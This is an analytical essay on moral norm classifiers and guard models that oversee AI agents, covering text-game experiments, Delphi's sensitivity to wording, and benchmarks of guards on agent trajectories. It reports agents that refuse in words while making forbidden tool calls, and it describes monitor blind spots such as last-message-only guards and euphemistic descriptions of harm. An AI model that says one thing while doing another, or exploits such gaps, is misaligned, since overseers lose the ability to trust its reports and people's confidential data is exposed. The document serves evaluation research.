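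The number that matters next is the detection rate, the share of harmful commands that score above 0.39. Hendrycks and colleagues plot it but do not print it. The AUROC does limit what it can be. Imagine a graph with the detection rate on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve. If the curve has no dents, and $t$ is the detection rate where the false positive rate is 10%, then the area has to satisfy

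$$0.45 + 0.5\,t \;\le\; 0.725 \;\le\; 1 - \frac{0.05}{t}.$$

The left side is the area under the flattest curve through that point, a curve made of two straight lines. The right side is the area under the fullest curve through that point, which rises in a straight line from the origin until it reaches 100%. Solving for $t$ gives a detection rate between 18% and 55%. If the scores of harmful and acceptable commands both follow bell curves of the same width, the rate is 33%.

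If 3% of 1,000 candidate commands are harmful, a classifier with a detection rate of 33% catches 10 of the 30 harmful commands and misses 20. It also flags 97 of the 970 acceptable ones, so 97 of its 107 flags are false. The 3% is a guess, but a reasonable one, because an agent that picks almost at random among the generated commands collects 2.75 points of harm per episode of up to 100 actions, and each harmful act adds at least one point. The next table repeats the calculation for places where harm is more common.

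| Assumed share of harmful commands | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Acceptable, flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 20 | 97 | 91% |
| 10% | 33 | 67 | 90 | 73% |
| 25% | 83 | 167 | 75 | 47% |

The result depends little on the detection rate. Even at 55%, the highest rate possible for a curve without dents, about 85% of the flags in the first row would be false.

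Accuracy alone would hide the drop in performance. In the first row, the classifier gets 88.3% of the commands right, only two points below its accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS test, but its MCC is 0.13, compared with roughly 0.8 on ETHICS.

### Less harm, but partly in two games

An agent can live with a lot of false flags as long as it has other things to do. If thirty acceptable commands are on offer and the classifier bans three of them, the agent usually picks another and carries on. Hendrycks and colleagues ran every version of their agent from five starting points in each of the 25 games, with these average results:

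| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Almost random choice of commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Learns from reward, no classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| With classifier and threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| With classifier, soft scores | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| With classifier, penalty on the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| With utilitarianism model and threshold | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| With oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
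| With oracle, penalty on the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The drop from 3.13 to 1.90 is a reduction of 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, probably because the difference was divided by 1.90 instead of 3.13. The same mistake seems to affect the figure for the most serious harms, where the paper gives a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34% instead of 26%. A table caption does give the 39% figure, for harm per percentage point of progress.

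The classifier therefore achieves about two-fifths of the oracle's reduction. The remaining gap is partly due to missing information rather than bad judgment. The oracle agent tries every candidate command in the game and checks which annotations it triggers, so it can detect that going west leads into a forbidden tent. A model that reads only "I go west." could not detect this, however it was trained.

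More than half of the total reduction in harm comes from two games. Harm fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, average harm fell by about a quarter, from 2.53 to 1.88.

In those two games, the almost random agent does far less harm (4.34 and 4.69) than the agent that learns, so the learning agent had probably settled on some harmful act that it repeated. Anything that disrupts this repetition will reduce harm. Even the utilitarianism model, whose scores barely separate good commands from bad ones, cut the totals to 2.51 and 3.48. None of the comparisons includes an agent with random flags on 10% of its commands, which would show how much of the improvement comes from disruption alone. I suspect a substantial part does in these two games and much less elsewhere, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

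The agent with the classifier did less harm from all five starting points in the games, with reductions between 22% and 51%. It also did less harm at every stage of training, which matters if its early mistakes have real consequences.

### When the classifier made things worse

In three games, the agent with the classifier did more harm than the agent without it. Harm rose from 1.76 to 2.39 in *Cutthroats*, from 2.60 to 2.86 in *Seastalker* and from 1.86 to 2.06 in *Zork II*. (The paper's text has harm falling in 23 of the 25 games, but its table shows 22.)

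These differences are small, and the 125 experiments per method allow only one run per starting point, so chance may explain some of them. A later study tested the classifier-guided agent again, with five runs each. The agent again did more harm with the classifier than without it in *Seastalker* and *Zork II*, but no longer in *Cutthroats*.

If the increases are real, they probably happen because the classifier wrongly flags harmless commands, which pushes the agent towards other commands and rooms. The games did offer harmless alternatives. In *Cutthroats*, for example, the agent did no harm with the oracle.

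The classifier's effect on points is harder to judge, because all these agents play the games so badly. It appears to reduce the share of points they earn only slightly, from 3.68% to 3.64%, but an agent that hardly gets past the opening rooms rarely needs any particular command. The experts finish the games with a harm score of 14.12 per episode, although their walkthroughs include few avoidable harmful acts. A more capable agent would therefore reach places where the only way forward is a command that a good classifier should flag, and places where a false flag blocks the one command that works.

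### Why the threshold helps

The soft version of the penalty did 27% more harm than the version with the threshold and earned fewer points. Harm rose in seven games compared with the agent that had no classifier at all, not three. The way the agent chooses its actions explains why. It does not always take the command with the highest Q-value, but draws one at random with probabilities

$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{Q(c,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(c,a_j)}}.$$

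Suppose two harmless commands have equal Q-values, and the classifier scores one at 0.05 and the other at 0.15. With $\gamma = 10$, the soft penalties are 0.5 and 1.5, so the agent is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely to choose the first command, even though both are harmless. With the 0.39 threshold, neither command is penalised and the agent is equally likely to choose either. A command that scores above the threshold receives the full penalty of 10, which divides its odds of being chosen by about 22,000.

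How an agent uses the verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the oracle's labels only to subtract 0.5 from the reward after each immoral act, harm was 1.26, ten times as high as when they used the same labels for policy shaping. An agent trained with the penalty has to commit harmful acts to learn that they reduce its reward. Behaviour is therefore an indirect measure of a classifier, and a difference between two agents may not reflect a difference between their classifiers.

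### GALAD: judging the commands in advance

That warning applies to the best-known follow-up. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, built an agent called GALAD that relies on Delphi, the 11-billion-parameter moral model, and gives it the scene as well as the command. Delphi is too slow to consult on every turn, so GALAD uses it before play begins:

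1. The researchers collected pairs of scenes and commands from people's playthroughs of more than 500 other games and from software that knows how to finish the games. None of the pairs come from the 25 test games.
2. Delphi reads each pair and estimates the probability that the command is bad in that scene.
3. A small command generator learns to imitate the commands, but gives less weight to the bad ones.
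4. The agent then plays and learns from reward as usual, choosing among the commands that this generator proposes.

For a scene $c$ and a command $a$, the training loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad} \mid c,a)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$ is the usual penalty for failing to predict the command and $\lambda$ is a constant. If Delphi puts the probability that "stab guard" is bad at 0.9, the example counts for a tenth of its normal weight. The generator sees few effective examples of stabbing, so it seldom proposes it.

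Ammanabrolu and colleagues count harmful acts without regard to degree, so their scores are lower than those in the previous table and not comparable with them:

| Agent | Harm score | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| ETHICS classifier | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| ETHICS classifier, generator with more training data | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
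| GALAD, plus a smaller Delphi during play | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with Delphi's verdicts reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| GALAD with oracle | 0.45 | 3.52% |

GALAD does 15% less harm than the agent with the ETHICS classifier. The paper's headline figure of 25% is the reduction in harm per point of progress, which is larger because GALAD also gets further in the games. When the degree of harm is counted, GALAD scores 1.66 and the agent with the ETHICS classifier scores 1.98, a difference of about 16%.

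This result supports GALAD as a whole, but it doesn't show that Delphi judges game commands better than the ETHICS classifier. The two agents differ in the size of the moral model, the judgments it was trained on, the context it receives, the data behind the command generator and the stage at which the model is applied. In the main version, Delphi also judges commands from other games rather than the states visited in the test games, and its judgments affect the test games only through the generator.

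Reversing Delphi's verdicts gives a cleaner comparison, because the data and the kind of generator stay the same. When the generator learned to prefer commands that Delphi classifies as bad, harm rose from 1.26 to 2.20. Delphi's verdicts on game commands must therefore contain real information about harm, even though its answers can change with the wording of a question.

Adding a second, smaller Delphi during play did not reduce harm further. This may be because it learned from the same judgments as the large one, and so would miss most of the harmful commands that the large one misses.

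GALAD again did much less harm overall with the oracle than without it (0.45 against 1.26), which leaves a good deal of room for improvement. But the oracle doesn't set a reliable lower limit on harm in this study, because in the game *The Lurking Horror* GALAD did more harm with it than without it (2.22 against 1.54).

### The same classifier with a different generator

Ammanabrolu and colleagues kept the ETHICS classifier and the policy shaping but trained the command generator on both of GALAD's datasets instead of one. The harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16, an increase of 46%. (The paper's figure is 31.4%, which is the difference as a share of the larger number.) Harm rose in 19 of the 25 games. In *Moonmist* it more than tripled, from 1.77 to 5.95, close to the 6.63 of the agent with no classifier.

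The classifier may have failed on the new commands, but the experiment does not show that it did. Suppose the classifier misses two-thirds of the harmful commands from either generator. If the new generator proposes 46% more of them, harm can rise by 46% even if the classifier's detection rate stays the same. Ammanabrolu and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the extra training data skews the agent towards harmful acts.

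Another possibility is that the detection rate falls because the new generator phrases its commands differently or produces subtler kinds of harm. The agent might also do more harm because it gets further in the games, as its slightly higher scores suggest. That explanation fails for *Moonmist*, where the agent's progress fell from 9.28% to 8.21% as its harm went up.

Two further measurements would separate these explanations: the classifier's AUROC on the new generator's commands, and the harm done by an agent with the new generator and no classifier. If that agent scored 3.4, the classifier would still be removing over a third of the harm, much as before, but if it scored 2.2, the classifier would be removing almost none. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report neither measurement, and the agent with reversed verdicts is a poor substitute because its generator is skewed towards bad commands.

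The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on an earlier measurement of a classifier-guided agent after changing components other than the classifier. Someone who had approved the first agent at 1.48 would have been badly wrong about the second, even though the classifier was the same.

### How far to trust the labels

All these scores are calculated as if the games' annotations were correct. Hendrycks and colleagues had two annotators label the same 42 scenarios independently, and they agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree in 95% of cases. This shows that people who share a set of written examples can apply it consistently, but it is little evidence that other people would agree with them.

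Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked the games' annotations with 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They showed each of 210 annotated moments to five workers, along with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally relevant. They agreed with the annotation on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, and on both that and whether it affected the agent or others 50% of the time. They agreed with the full label, which also includes how good or bad the act was, only 24% of the time, so the researchers left the degrees out of their main results.

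The workers did not agree especially well with each other either. Two workers gave overlapping answers on whether an act was good or bad in 83% of cases, but most of the annotated acts are bad, so a lot of agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some annotations make the disagreement easy to understand. Trying to take a chair from the host's house in *Suspect* counts as harm, and so does asking the blind guard in *Ballyhoo* about his past once too often. The annotators judged each act *pro tanto*, setting aside anything that might outweigh the harm, while the workers could see the preceding turns and consider the circumstances.

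This matters for the 72.5% because the ETHICS classifier learned partly from Mechanical Turk workers, while the test uses labels that computer-science students assigned with a rubric. The workers may also have let pass some of the harmful commands that the classifier "misses". Conversely, ordinary people might agree with some of the classifier's false flags, but nobody has checked how many, because all 210 moments already had annotations.

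## Do rewording and combining acts change the verdict?

In the adventure games, the program words every query the same way. It sends "I take money", but a norm classifier might give a different score to "I pick up the coins" or "I help myself to the cash". In one of the small TextWorld games, an unlucky set of phrasings changed what the agent learned.

A norm classifier should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. "I took twenty dollars from my sister's purse" and "I helped myself to a twenty out of my sister's handbag" are equally wrong. The classifier should also change its verdict when a morally important fact changes, even if few words do. "I took twenty dollars from my sister's purse because she asked me to" is fine. This third sentence shares more words with the first than the second does, so a classifier that relies on shared words will tend to get both cases wrong.

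Accuracy alone measures neither ability. Suppose a classifier is right about 92.7% of sentences, and about 92.7% of the same sentences after someone has reworded them. If it gets the same sentences wrong both times, no verdict changes. If it gets different ones wrong, the verdict changes for 2 × 7.3 = 14.6% of them. To find out which, one has to compare the verdicts pair by pair. For a sentence $x$ and an edited version $x'$, the two rates of interest are

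$$P\big(\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x) \mid y(x') = y(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x) \mid y(x') \neq y(x)\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's verdict and $y$ the right one. The first rate should be 0 and the second 1. A model that calls everything acceptable gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second, so a test needs both kinds of edit.

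### Delphi on familiar and new situations

Delphi, the moral model behind GALAD, had better preparation for this than most, because its training data vary both the grammar and the circumstances of many acts. Jiang and colleagues tested it on examples it had not seen from the same bank of judgments:

| Task | Delphi | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sort acts into positive, discretionary and negative | 79.6% | 40.6% |
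| Sort acts into negative and everything else | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a stated judgment | 98.1% | 50.0% |

(The last column comes from a second held-out set, on which Delphi's scores are nearly the same.)

The third task is easier than it looks, because a program made the statements Delphi had to reject by taking rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and changing "kind" to "rude". The overall figure that Jiang and colleagues report, 92.8%, equals the average of two rates, 91.2% and 94.3%, at which crowdworkers found Delphi's free-text answers plausible. That is a more lenient standard than picking the right label out of three.

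To go beyond the bank, the team wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from a simple act and then adding or changing circumstances. Delphi disapproves of "mowing the lawn at night" but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong again. Delphi got 88.7% of the 259 right. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, reached 75.4% with three worked examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. (The paper puts Delphi's lead at 16.1 points, which is its lead over the weaker of the two.)

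Delphi's score of 88.7% is four points below its 92.7% on the bank. With 259 cases, the margin of error is also about four points, so the drop may not be real. Jiang and colleagues call the result "remarkable generalization", but the team that built the model also wrote the test. The score also counts each situation separately. If the situations came in pairs, Delphi's roughly 29 mistakes could affect anywhere from 15 to 29 of the 130 pairs without changing its accuracy.

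In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trace some of this ability to the training examples. A model that learned only from bare acts such as "speaking" reached 87.1% on the bank. One that also learned from acts with circumstances, such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7% with a seventh as many examples. The variety of examples therefore matters more than their number, at least at this scale. They also found that a thousandth of the training data is enough to reach 86.9%, against 93.2% with all of it, which suggests that many of the bank's examples don't require fine distinctions.

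### What outsiders found

Delphi went online as a public demo in October 2021, and people soon began to look for its weaknesses. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi labeled "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. The second phrase is not quite a rewording of the first, since a cyborg is still partly human and a person could defend the different verdicts.

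Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports a series in which only the amount of money changes. The verdict is "reasonable" for spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children, "okay" for $15,000 and $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. The verdict stays favorable while the sum grows a millionfold, which is a failure of the second kind unless one thinks $15 million is an acceptable amount to spend on presents.

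Classifiers also have trouble with added excuses. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers say that it "struggles with judging potentially unlawful actions". Their example is running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse. An emergency might excuse it, so a classifier can't ignore all stated reasons.

Such examples prove that the failures exist but are weak evidence of how common the failures are, because people share the strange answers and not the ordinary ones. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested the demo more systematically by rewriting standard psychology questionnaires as statements and typing them in. They expected some inconsistency because Delphi's training labels average over many people with different views.

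Delphi handled plain rewording well. One questionnaire has 15 statements about concrete moral issues, such as "I am proud of my country's history". Delphi agreed with all of them and with the rephrased versions, and it rejected almost all the direct negations. It did worse with small qualifying words. It nearly always agreed with statements of the form "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently because whatever is always true is also sometimes true. But people usually take "sometimes" to mean "not always", which is why an agent's report that it "sometimes checks with the customer before charging the card" would alarm a manager.

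Fraser and colleagues also used a scale that measures utilitarian views. Delphi agreed with every scenario in which people's welfare counts equally and with none in which someone does harm for a greater good. These answers could come from a consistent rule against such trade-offs or from a failure to take account of the clause that mentions the greater good. Delphi accepts killing a bear to save a child, which suggests that it can respond to a clause like that, at least when the victim isn't human.

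### Small edits to moral stories

Fitzgerald (2024) tested both demands on the same classifier in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, a course project. He used Moral Stories, one of the datasets in Delphi's bank. Each story, written by a crowdworker, gives a social norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action and its consequence. A classifier built on RoBERTa judged whether the action was moral and got 99.6% of 2,000 ordinary test examples right.

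That figure may not hold for agents. Fitzgerald notes that earlier classifiers for this dataset reached 84% from the action alone, 92% from the action and the norm, and 99% only with the rest of the story, including the consequence. An agent asks for a verdict before it acts, when there is no consequence to include.

A contrast set is a test that someone makes by changing existing examples as little as possible, to see where the model's verdict flips. Fitzgerald worked from the first 333 stories. He edited most of them by hand and had ChatGPT swap the names and genders. Some edits should leave the verdict alone and others should reverse it:

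| Edit | Example | Should the verdict change? | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different norm | "It's rude to wake people up" becomes "It's rude to let people sleep in too late" | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Names or genders | Joan and Mitch trade places on a date | No | 324 | 100% |
| Open moral comment | Dave "behaves inappropriately by" consoling a colleague | No | 227 | 77.1% |
| Slanted description | Murray "threateningly" puts out a hand for a cat to sniff | No | 101 | 59.4% |
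| Setting | Clean sneakers are for tonight's dance, not for school | Yes | 35 | 71.4% |
| Behaviour | Lori goes to the beach and leaves her newborn in the crib | Yes | 107 | 51.4% |
| Occupation | A smiling judge presides over a murder trial, not an acting contest | Yes | 15 | 53.3% |
| Object | A child gives classmates candy cigarettes, not real ones | Yes | 23 | 26.1% |
| Other wording | Brad's wife is losing weight, not gaining it | Yes | 6 | 33.3% |

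Across the five kinds of edit that change a fact, the classifier's combined accuracy is 51.6%. It was right about nearly all the originals, and these edits reverse the right answer, so a classifier that ignored them would score close to zero. The 51.6% therefore means that the classifier changed its verdict for about half of the edits, not that it was guessing. When only the object changed, it changed its verdict in 6 of 23 cases, which is a small sample.

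By the same conversion, the classifier changed its verdict for about 23% of the open moral comments and 41% of the slanted descriptions, although neither edit should have made a difference. It responded to a loaded adverb nearly as often as to a change in what happened (41% against 52%), and with samples of this size chance could account for the difference. This is a problem when the classifier supervises an agent, because the agent or the software around it often writes the description.

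These numbers probably understate how well the classifier performs, for several reasons. One person seems to have both made the edits and chosen the new labels, some of which are debatable. In one story George calls an ambulance for a small cut from a nail, which the original labels as immoral. Fitzgerald makes the nail rusty and labels the call as moral, although the cut still barely bleeds and the ambulance crew is still annoyed, which strongly hints that George did something wrong. Some of the slanted descriptions also change a fact, since holding out a hand threateningly is different from just holding it out. And Fitzgerald in places refers to the original stories as training data. If the classifier had trained on them, it could have memorized the old labels, which would make the edited versions harder than new stories of the same kind.

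However, the paper's reported overall accuracy of 83.7% on 851 edited examples is too high. The 851 examples exclude the 324 name and gender swaps, but the percentage is correct only if those swaps, on which accuracy was 100%, are included. Accuracy on the 851 examples alone is 77.6%.

### Three harmless steps

So far, each text has described a whole act. As the example of the shop's till showed, an agent can also do wrong through steps that are each innocent. Suppose an office agent handles the payroll and also puts together the staff newsletter. It takes three steps:

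1. "I open the salary spreadsheet."
2. "I paste the table into the draft."
3. "I send the draft to all staff."

Suppose an agent takes three steps that are each part of its job but together tell everyone in the company what everyone else earns. If the classifier scored the steps 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06, each would fall far below the threshold of 0.39 from the adventure games, and so would their sum of 0.15.

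A better way of combining the scores would not solve this. If the first step were "I open the lunch menu" instead, it might also score 0.05, since opening either file is ordinary for this agent. The other two steps would be unchanged, so they would get the same scores as before. Any rule $g$ that combines the three scores, however complicated, would then return the same value, $g(0.05, 0.04, 0.06)$, for both sequences. One sequence is a serious breach of privacy and the other is harmless, so the rule must be wrong about one of them. In reality the salary file might score a little higher than the menu, but a rule that relied on this difference would also flag the agent for opening the salary spreadsheet, correcting a typo and saving it.

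Order matters as well. An agent that copies a folder over its backup and then deletes the original has tidied up. If it deletes the folder's contents first and then copies the empty folder over the backup, it has destroyed both copies. Adding up a score for each step gives the same total in both cases, because the steps are the same.

The classifier could instead judge a single description of the whole sequence, but a person or program would have to write that description, and its wording could again affect the verdict. "I sent out the staff newsletter" and "I sent everyone's salary to all staff" are both true of the three steps. Fitzgerald imagines a worse case, in which an agent describes blackmailing a politician as helping him "re-orient his policy objectives". Guard models for tool-using agents avoid some of this problem by working from the full record of what the agent did, although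 they also have difficulties with long sequences.

### How recent models combine two acts

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how ten recent general-purpose language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, combine judgments. In its benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, a model reads descriptions of two people and says which one is morally better. The person it picks gains points and the other loses points under the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players.

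In the first round each person has done one thing, taken from a list of 229 acts, so every act ends up with a rating. In the second round each person has done two things. There are 160 of these two-act people, and they get ratings of their own. For each model, Zhang and colleagues then fitted the line

$$E_{\text{comp}} = \beta\,\big[E(a_1) + E(a_2)\big] + \alpha + \varepsilon,$$

where $E(a_1)$ and $E(a_2)$ are the ratings of the two acts alone, $E_{\text{comp}}$ is the rating of the person who did both, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants for that model, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum fails to predict.

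On average, the summed ratings explain 73% of the variance in the combined ratings, ranging from 56% to 80% across models. The other 27% is partly noise, because each act and each person took part in only about 15 comparisons per model. But it isn't all noise, because a pair of acts that does better or worse than its sum predicts in one model tends to do the same in the others, with an average correlation of 0.57.

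As part of their shared pattern, the models give extra weight to the more extreme act. For example, one person ran into a burning building to save a stranger but also punched a friend in an argument, while another did two small kindnesses. Across pairs of this type, the summed ratings are almost identical, at 2,119 and 2,120, yet all ten models rate people with the extreme virtue higher. The average gap is 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. The effect is small but consistent, and it held up in several checks, including one that relabelled the acts according to human judgments of how extreme they are. People with two minor wrongs were also rated higher than people with one grave wrong and one small kindness, though the sums match less closely there.

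All ten models favoured the same person in each of five comparisons of this kind, but 25 human participants agreed with them 62% of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split. When the sums clearly favoured one person, the participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. The models may therefore be applying a shared rule where people have no settled view. A developer who uses a second model to check the first would rarely discover this, because the two models would usually agree.

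The 73% figure likely overstates how well adding up scores would work for an agent's supervisor. Zhang and colleagues had the models judge *people* on the basis of two unrelated acts, such as an act of care and an act of loyalty, in random order. Punching a friend has no effect on what happens in the burning building, whereas pasting a table matters only because of what the agent opened before and whom it writes to next. The design also leaves out morally neutral acts, which make up most of an agent's steps. Adding should work unusually well under these conditions, yet it still misses a systematic part of the verdict.

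These results don't show whether recent models are steadier than Delphi when someone rewords an act. Zhang and colleagues used only one wording of their question and list other wordings as untested, and the models that Fraser and colleagues and Fitzgerald examined are several years old. General models have become better at predicting moral labels without special training. The 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues reports 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4 on Delphi's bank. But a model can improve on average and still change its answer with the phrasing. A developer could test a particular agent in an afternoon by rewording a few hundred of its own queries, changing one decisive fact in a few hundred others, and counting how often the verdict changes in each set.

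## Do today's guard models lose accuracy on tool-using agents?

Developers now use guard models to monitor agents that send email, move money and write code. Most guards are language models further trained to moderate chatbots, using single prompts and short dialogues. An agent instead produces a trajectory, the full record of its observations, actions and tool outputs in one task. Several well-known guards do little better than guessing on trajectories. It is unclear how much of this comes from the unfamiliar input, because the same tests also gave the guards a different question from the one they were trained to answer and included many harms that are not on the guards' lists of harm categories.

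### What the guards look for

A guard's instructions usually list forbidden content. The list for Qwen3Guard, from the makers of the Qwen language models, includes illegal acts, sexual content, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright violations. PolyGuard has 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation and elections. These lists overlap only partly with everyday social norms. Feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog is plainly wrong but fits few of the categories, while copying a song lyric may break a policy without seeming immoral to anyone.

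Harm in an agent's work is different again. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) classifies it by 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of damage. The ways of failing include acting without confirmation, giving a tool the wrong parameters and wasting the user's resources. In one example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The address book has three people of that name, and the agent picks the coworker without asking, although every line of the record reads as harmless.

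The evidence on guards bears on norm classifiers only indirectly. Both kinds of model learn from short texts and then have to judge what an agent does, so if one fails, the other may too. But part of any loss in guards' accuracy comes from concept shift, because they learn a content policy and are then tested on an agent's duties. That part could be smaller or larger for a model trained on everyday norms. Rashly sending money to the wrong person is closer to the lessons of *Goofus & Gallant* than to a list of forbidden topics. Liu and colleagues did not test a norm classifier, so their results can't show how much accuracy one would lose.

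### Three sets of agent records

Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ran nine existing guards on three benchmarks. In each, slightly more or exactly half of the records are unsafe:

- R-Judge has 569 records, about five turns long on average, from areas such as programming, the web and internet-connected devices.
- ASSE-Safety covers harm that agents do through their own mistakes, with no malicious user or attacker involved.
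- ATBench has 500 records of about nine turns each, with 1,575 different tools. Language models wrote the records and four of them voted on the labels. People then checked all 227 records on which the four had disagreed, and a fifth of the others.

Each cell below shows accuracy as a percentage, followed in brackets by recall, the percentage of unsafe records that the model flagged.

| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
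|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 47.7 (1.0) | 47.2 (7.0) | 50.9 (2.8) |
| Qwen3Guard | 40.6 (5.5) | 48.2 (15.8) | 55.3 (10.8) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 61.2 (46.4) | 54.5 (24.7) | 53.3 (6.8) |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 63.8 (56.4) | 56.3 (27.8) | 58.1 (16.4) |
| PolyGuard | 54.3 (87.9) | 56.3 (49.4) | 73.8 (87.6) |
| ShieldAgent | 81.0 (98.7) | 79.6 (90.5) | 76.0 (58.4) |
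| GPT-5.2, general model | 90.8 (97.0) | 77.4 (74.4) | 90.0 (97.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, general model | 94.3 (95.3) | 78.5 (72.5) | 87.2 (80.8) |
| Qwen3-4B, general model | 68.4 (62.4) | 60.9 (33.1) | 61.6 (52.8) |
| AgentDoG, trained from Qwen3-4B | 91.8 (98.0) | 80.4 (77.3) | 92.8 (95.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general model | 53.7 (100.0) | 55.2 (98.3) | 49.6 (99.2) |
| AgentDoG, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 (97.3) | 81.1 (87.2) | 87.6 (98.4) |

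The weakest guards pass nearly everything as safe. ShieldGemma's scores on ATBench correspond to nine flagged records out of 500, seven of them actually unsafe. Llama Guard 3 found 17 of the 250 unsafe records and raised no false alarms. PolyGuard, by contrast, found 219 of the 250 but also flagged about 100 of the 250 safe records.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak scores mainly to distribution shift, since most guards were trained on prompts and short chats. They think the general models also follow instructions better. ShieldAgent's accuracy, between 76% and 81%, fits their explanation, because its instructions, unlike those of the other existing guards, tell it to consider the tools and actions in the record as well as the text.

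The general models' scores on ATBench may be inflated, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were two of the four models that voted on the labels. Voting on the labels doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since a third voter, QwQ-32B, reached only 63.0% when Liu and colleagues tested it like the others.

### The guards had a narrower question

The AgentDoG version with 4 billion parameters far outperforms the ShieldGemma version with 27 billion, so size does not explain the gap. The instructions are a more serious problem for the comparison. Liu and colleagues ran each existing guard with its own standard instructions, and those of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard limit the assessment to the last message. Suppose an agent emails everyone's salary to all staff in its second step and finishes with "The newsletter is out." The last message is harmless, so a guard following these instructions would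 correctly answer "safe", but the benchmark would count that answer as wrong.

ShieldGemma was also at a disadvantage because it can process only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, too few for many of the records. Liu and colleagues therefore split each record into exchanges and counted only those between the user and the agent. If the agent did something unsafe in response to a tool's output, ShieldGemma's verdict on that exchange did not count. The general models were given the whole record and AgentDoG's instructions to look for any unsafe action.

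A fairer comparison sits in the same table. AgentDoG and the general model it was trained from have the same size and the same instructions, and differ only in the extra training. Liu and colleagues produced the training data like this:

1. A program picks a source of risk, a way of failing and a kind of harm, and decides whether the agent will avoid the danger or fall for it.
2. A language model plans a task of several steps with real tool descriptions and marks the step where the danger appears.
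3. Other models write the user's request, the tool outputs and the agent's responses.
4. Automatic checks throw out about half of the records, for instance because a tool call is malformed or the harm doesn't match the plan.

With this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose 23 points on R-Judge, 20 on ASSE-Safety and 31 on ATBench. The Llama model had labelled almost every record unsafe before training, so part of its gain came simply from labelling some records safe.

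These gains show that training on trajectories helps a great deal, but not how much accuracy a chat-trained guard loses on trajectories. To measure that loss, the researchers would have had to give Llama Guard the full question or compare its scores on trajectories with its scores on chats. The gains also vary by benchmark. Averaged over the three models that Liu and colleagues trained, they are 24 and 22 points on the first two benchmarks and 32 on ATBench, whose records come from the same production process as the training data. ATBench uses different tools, but a model can still learn patterns specific to the software that generated the records.

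AgentDoG is also much better at detecting that a record is unsafe than at identifying how the agent failed. On unsafe records from ATBench, a version trained for diagnosis chose the correct failure mode from the list of 14 in 32.4% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the best general model.

### Refusing in words, acting anyway

A guard that reads only the last message does damage mainly when an agent's words don't match its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested acting models, not guards, in six fields such as medicine, finance and law. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, received requests for confidential data and tools that could fetch it. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the final message.

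All six models sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried the clinical records. The models contradicted themselves in this way in 219 of about 4,500 runs with an improper request, or roughly one in twenty, even when the instructions told them to verify that a request was authorised before calling any tool.

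Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text written after all tool calls had ended. Their count of runs where a model refused in words but acted anyway therefore includes any where it opened the patient files, noticed what they were and declined to pass them on, because it had still opened them. A guard given only the closing message would have received a polite refusal in all 219 runs.

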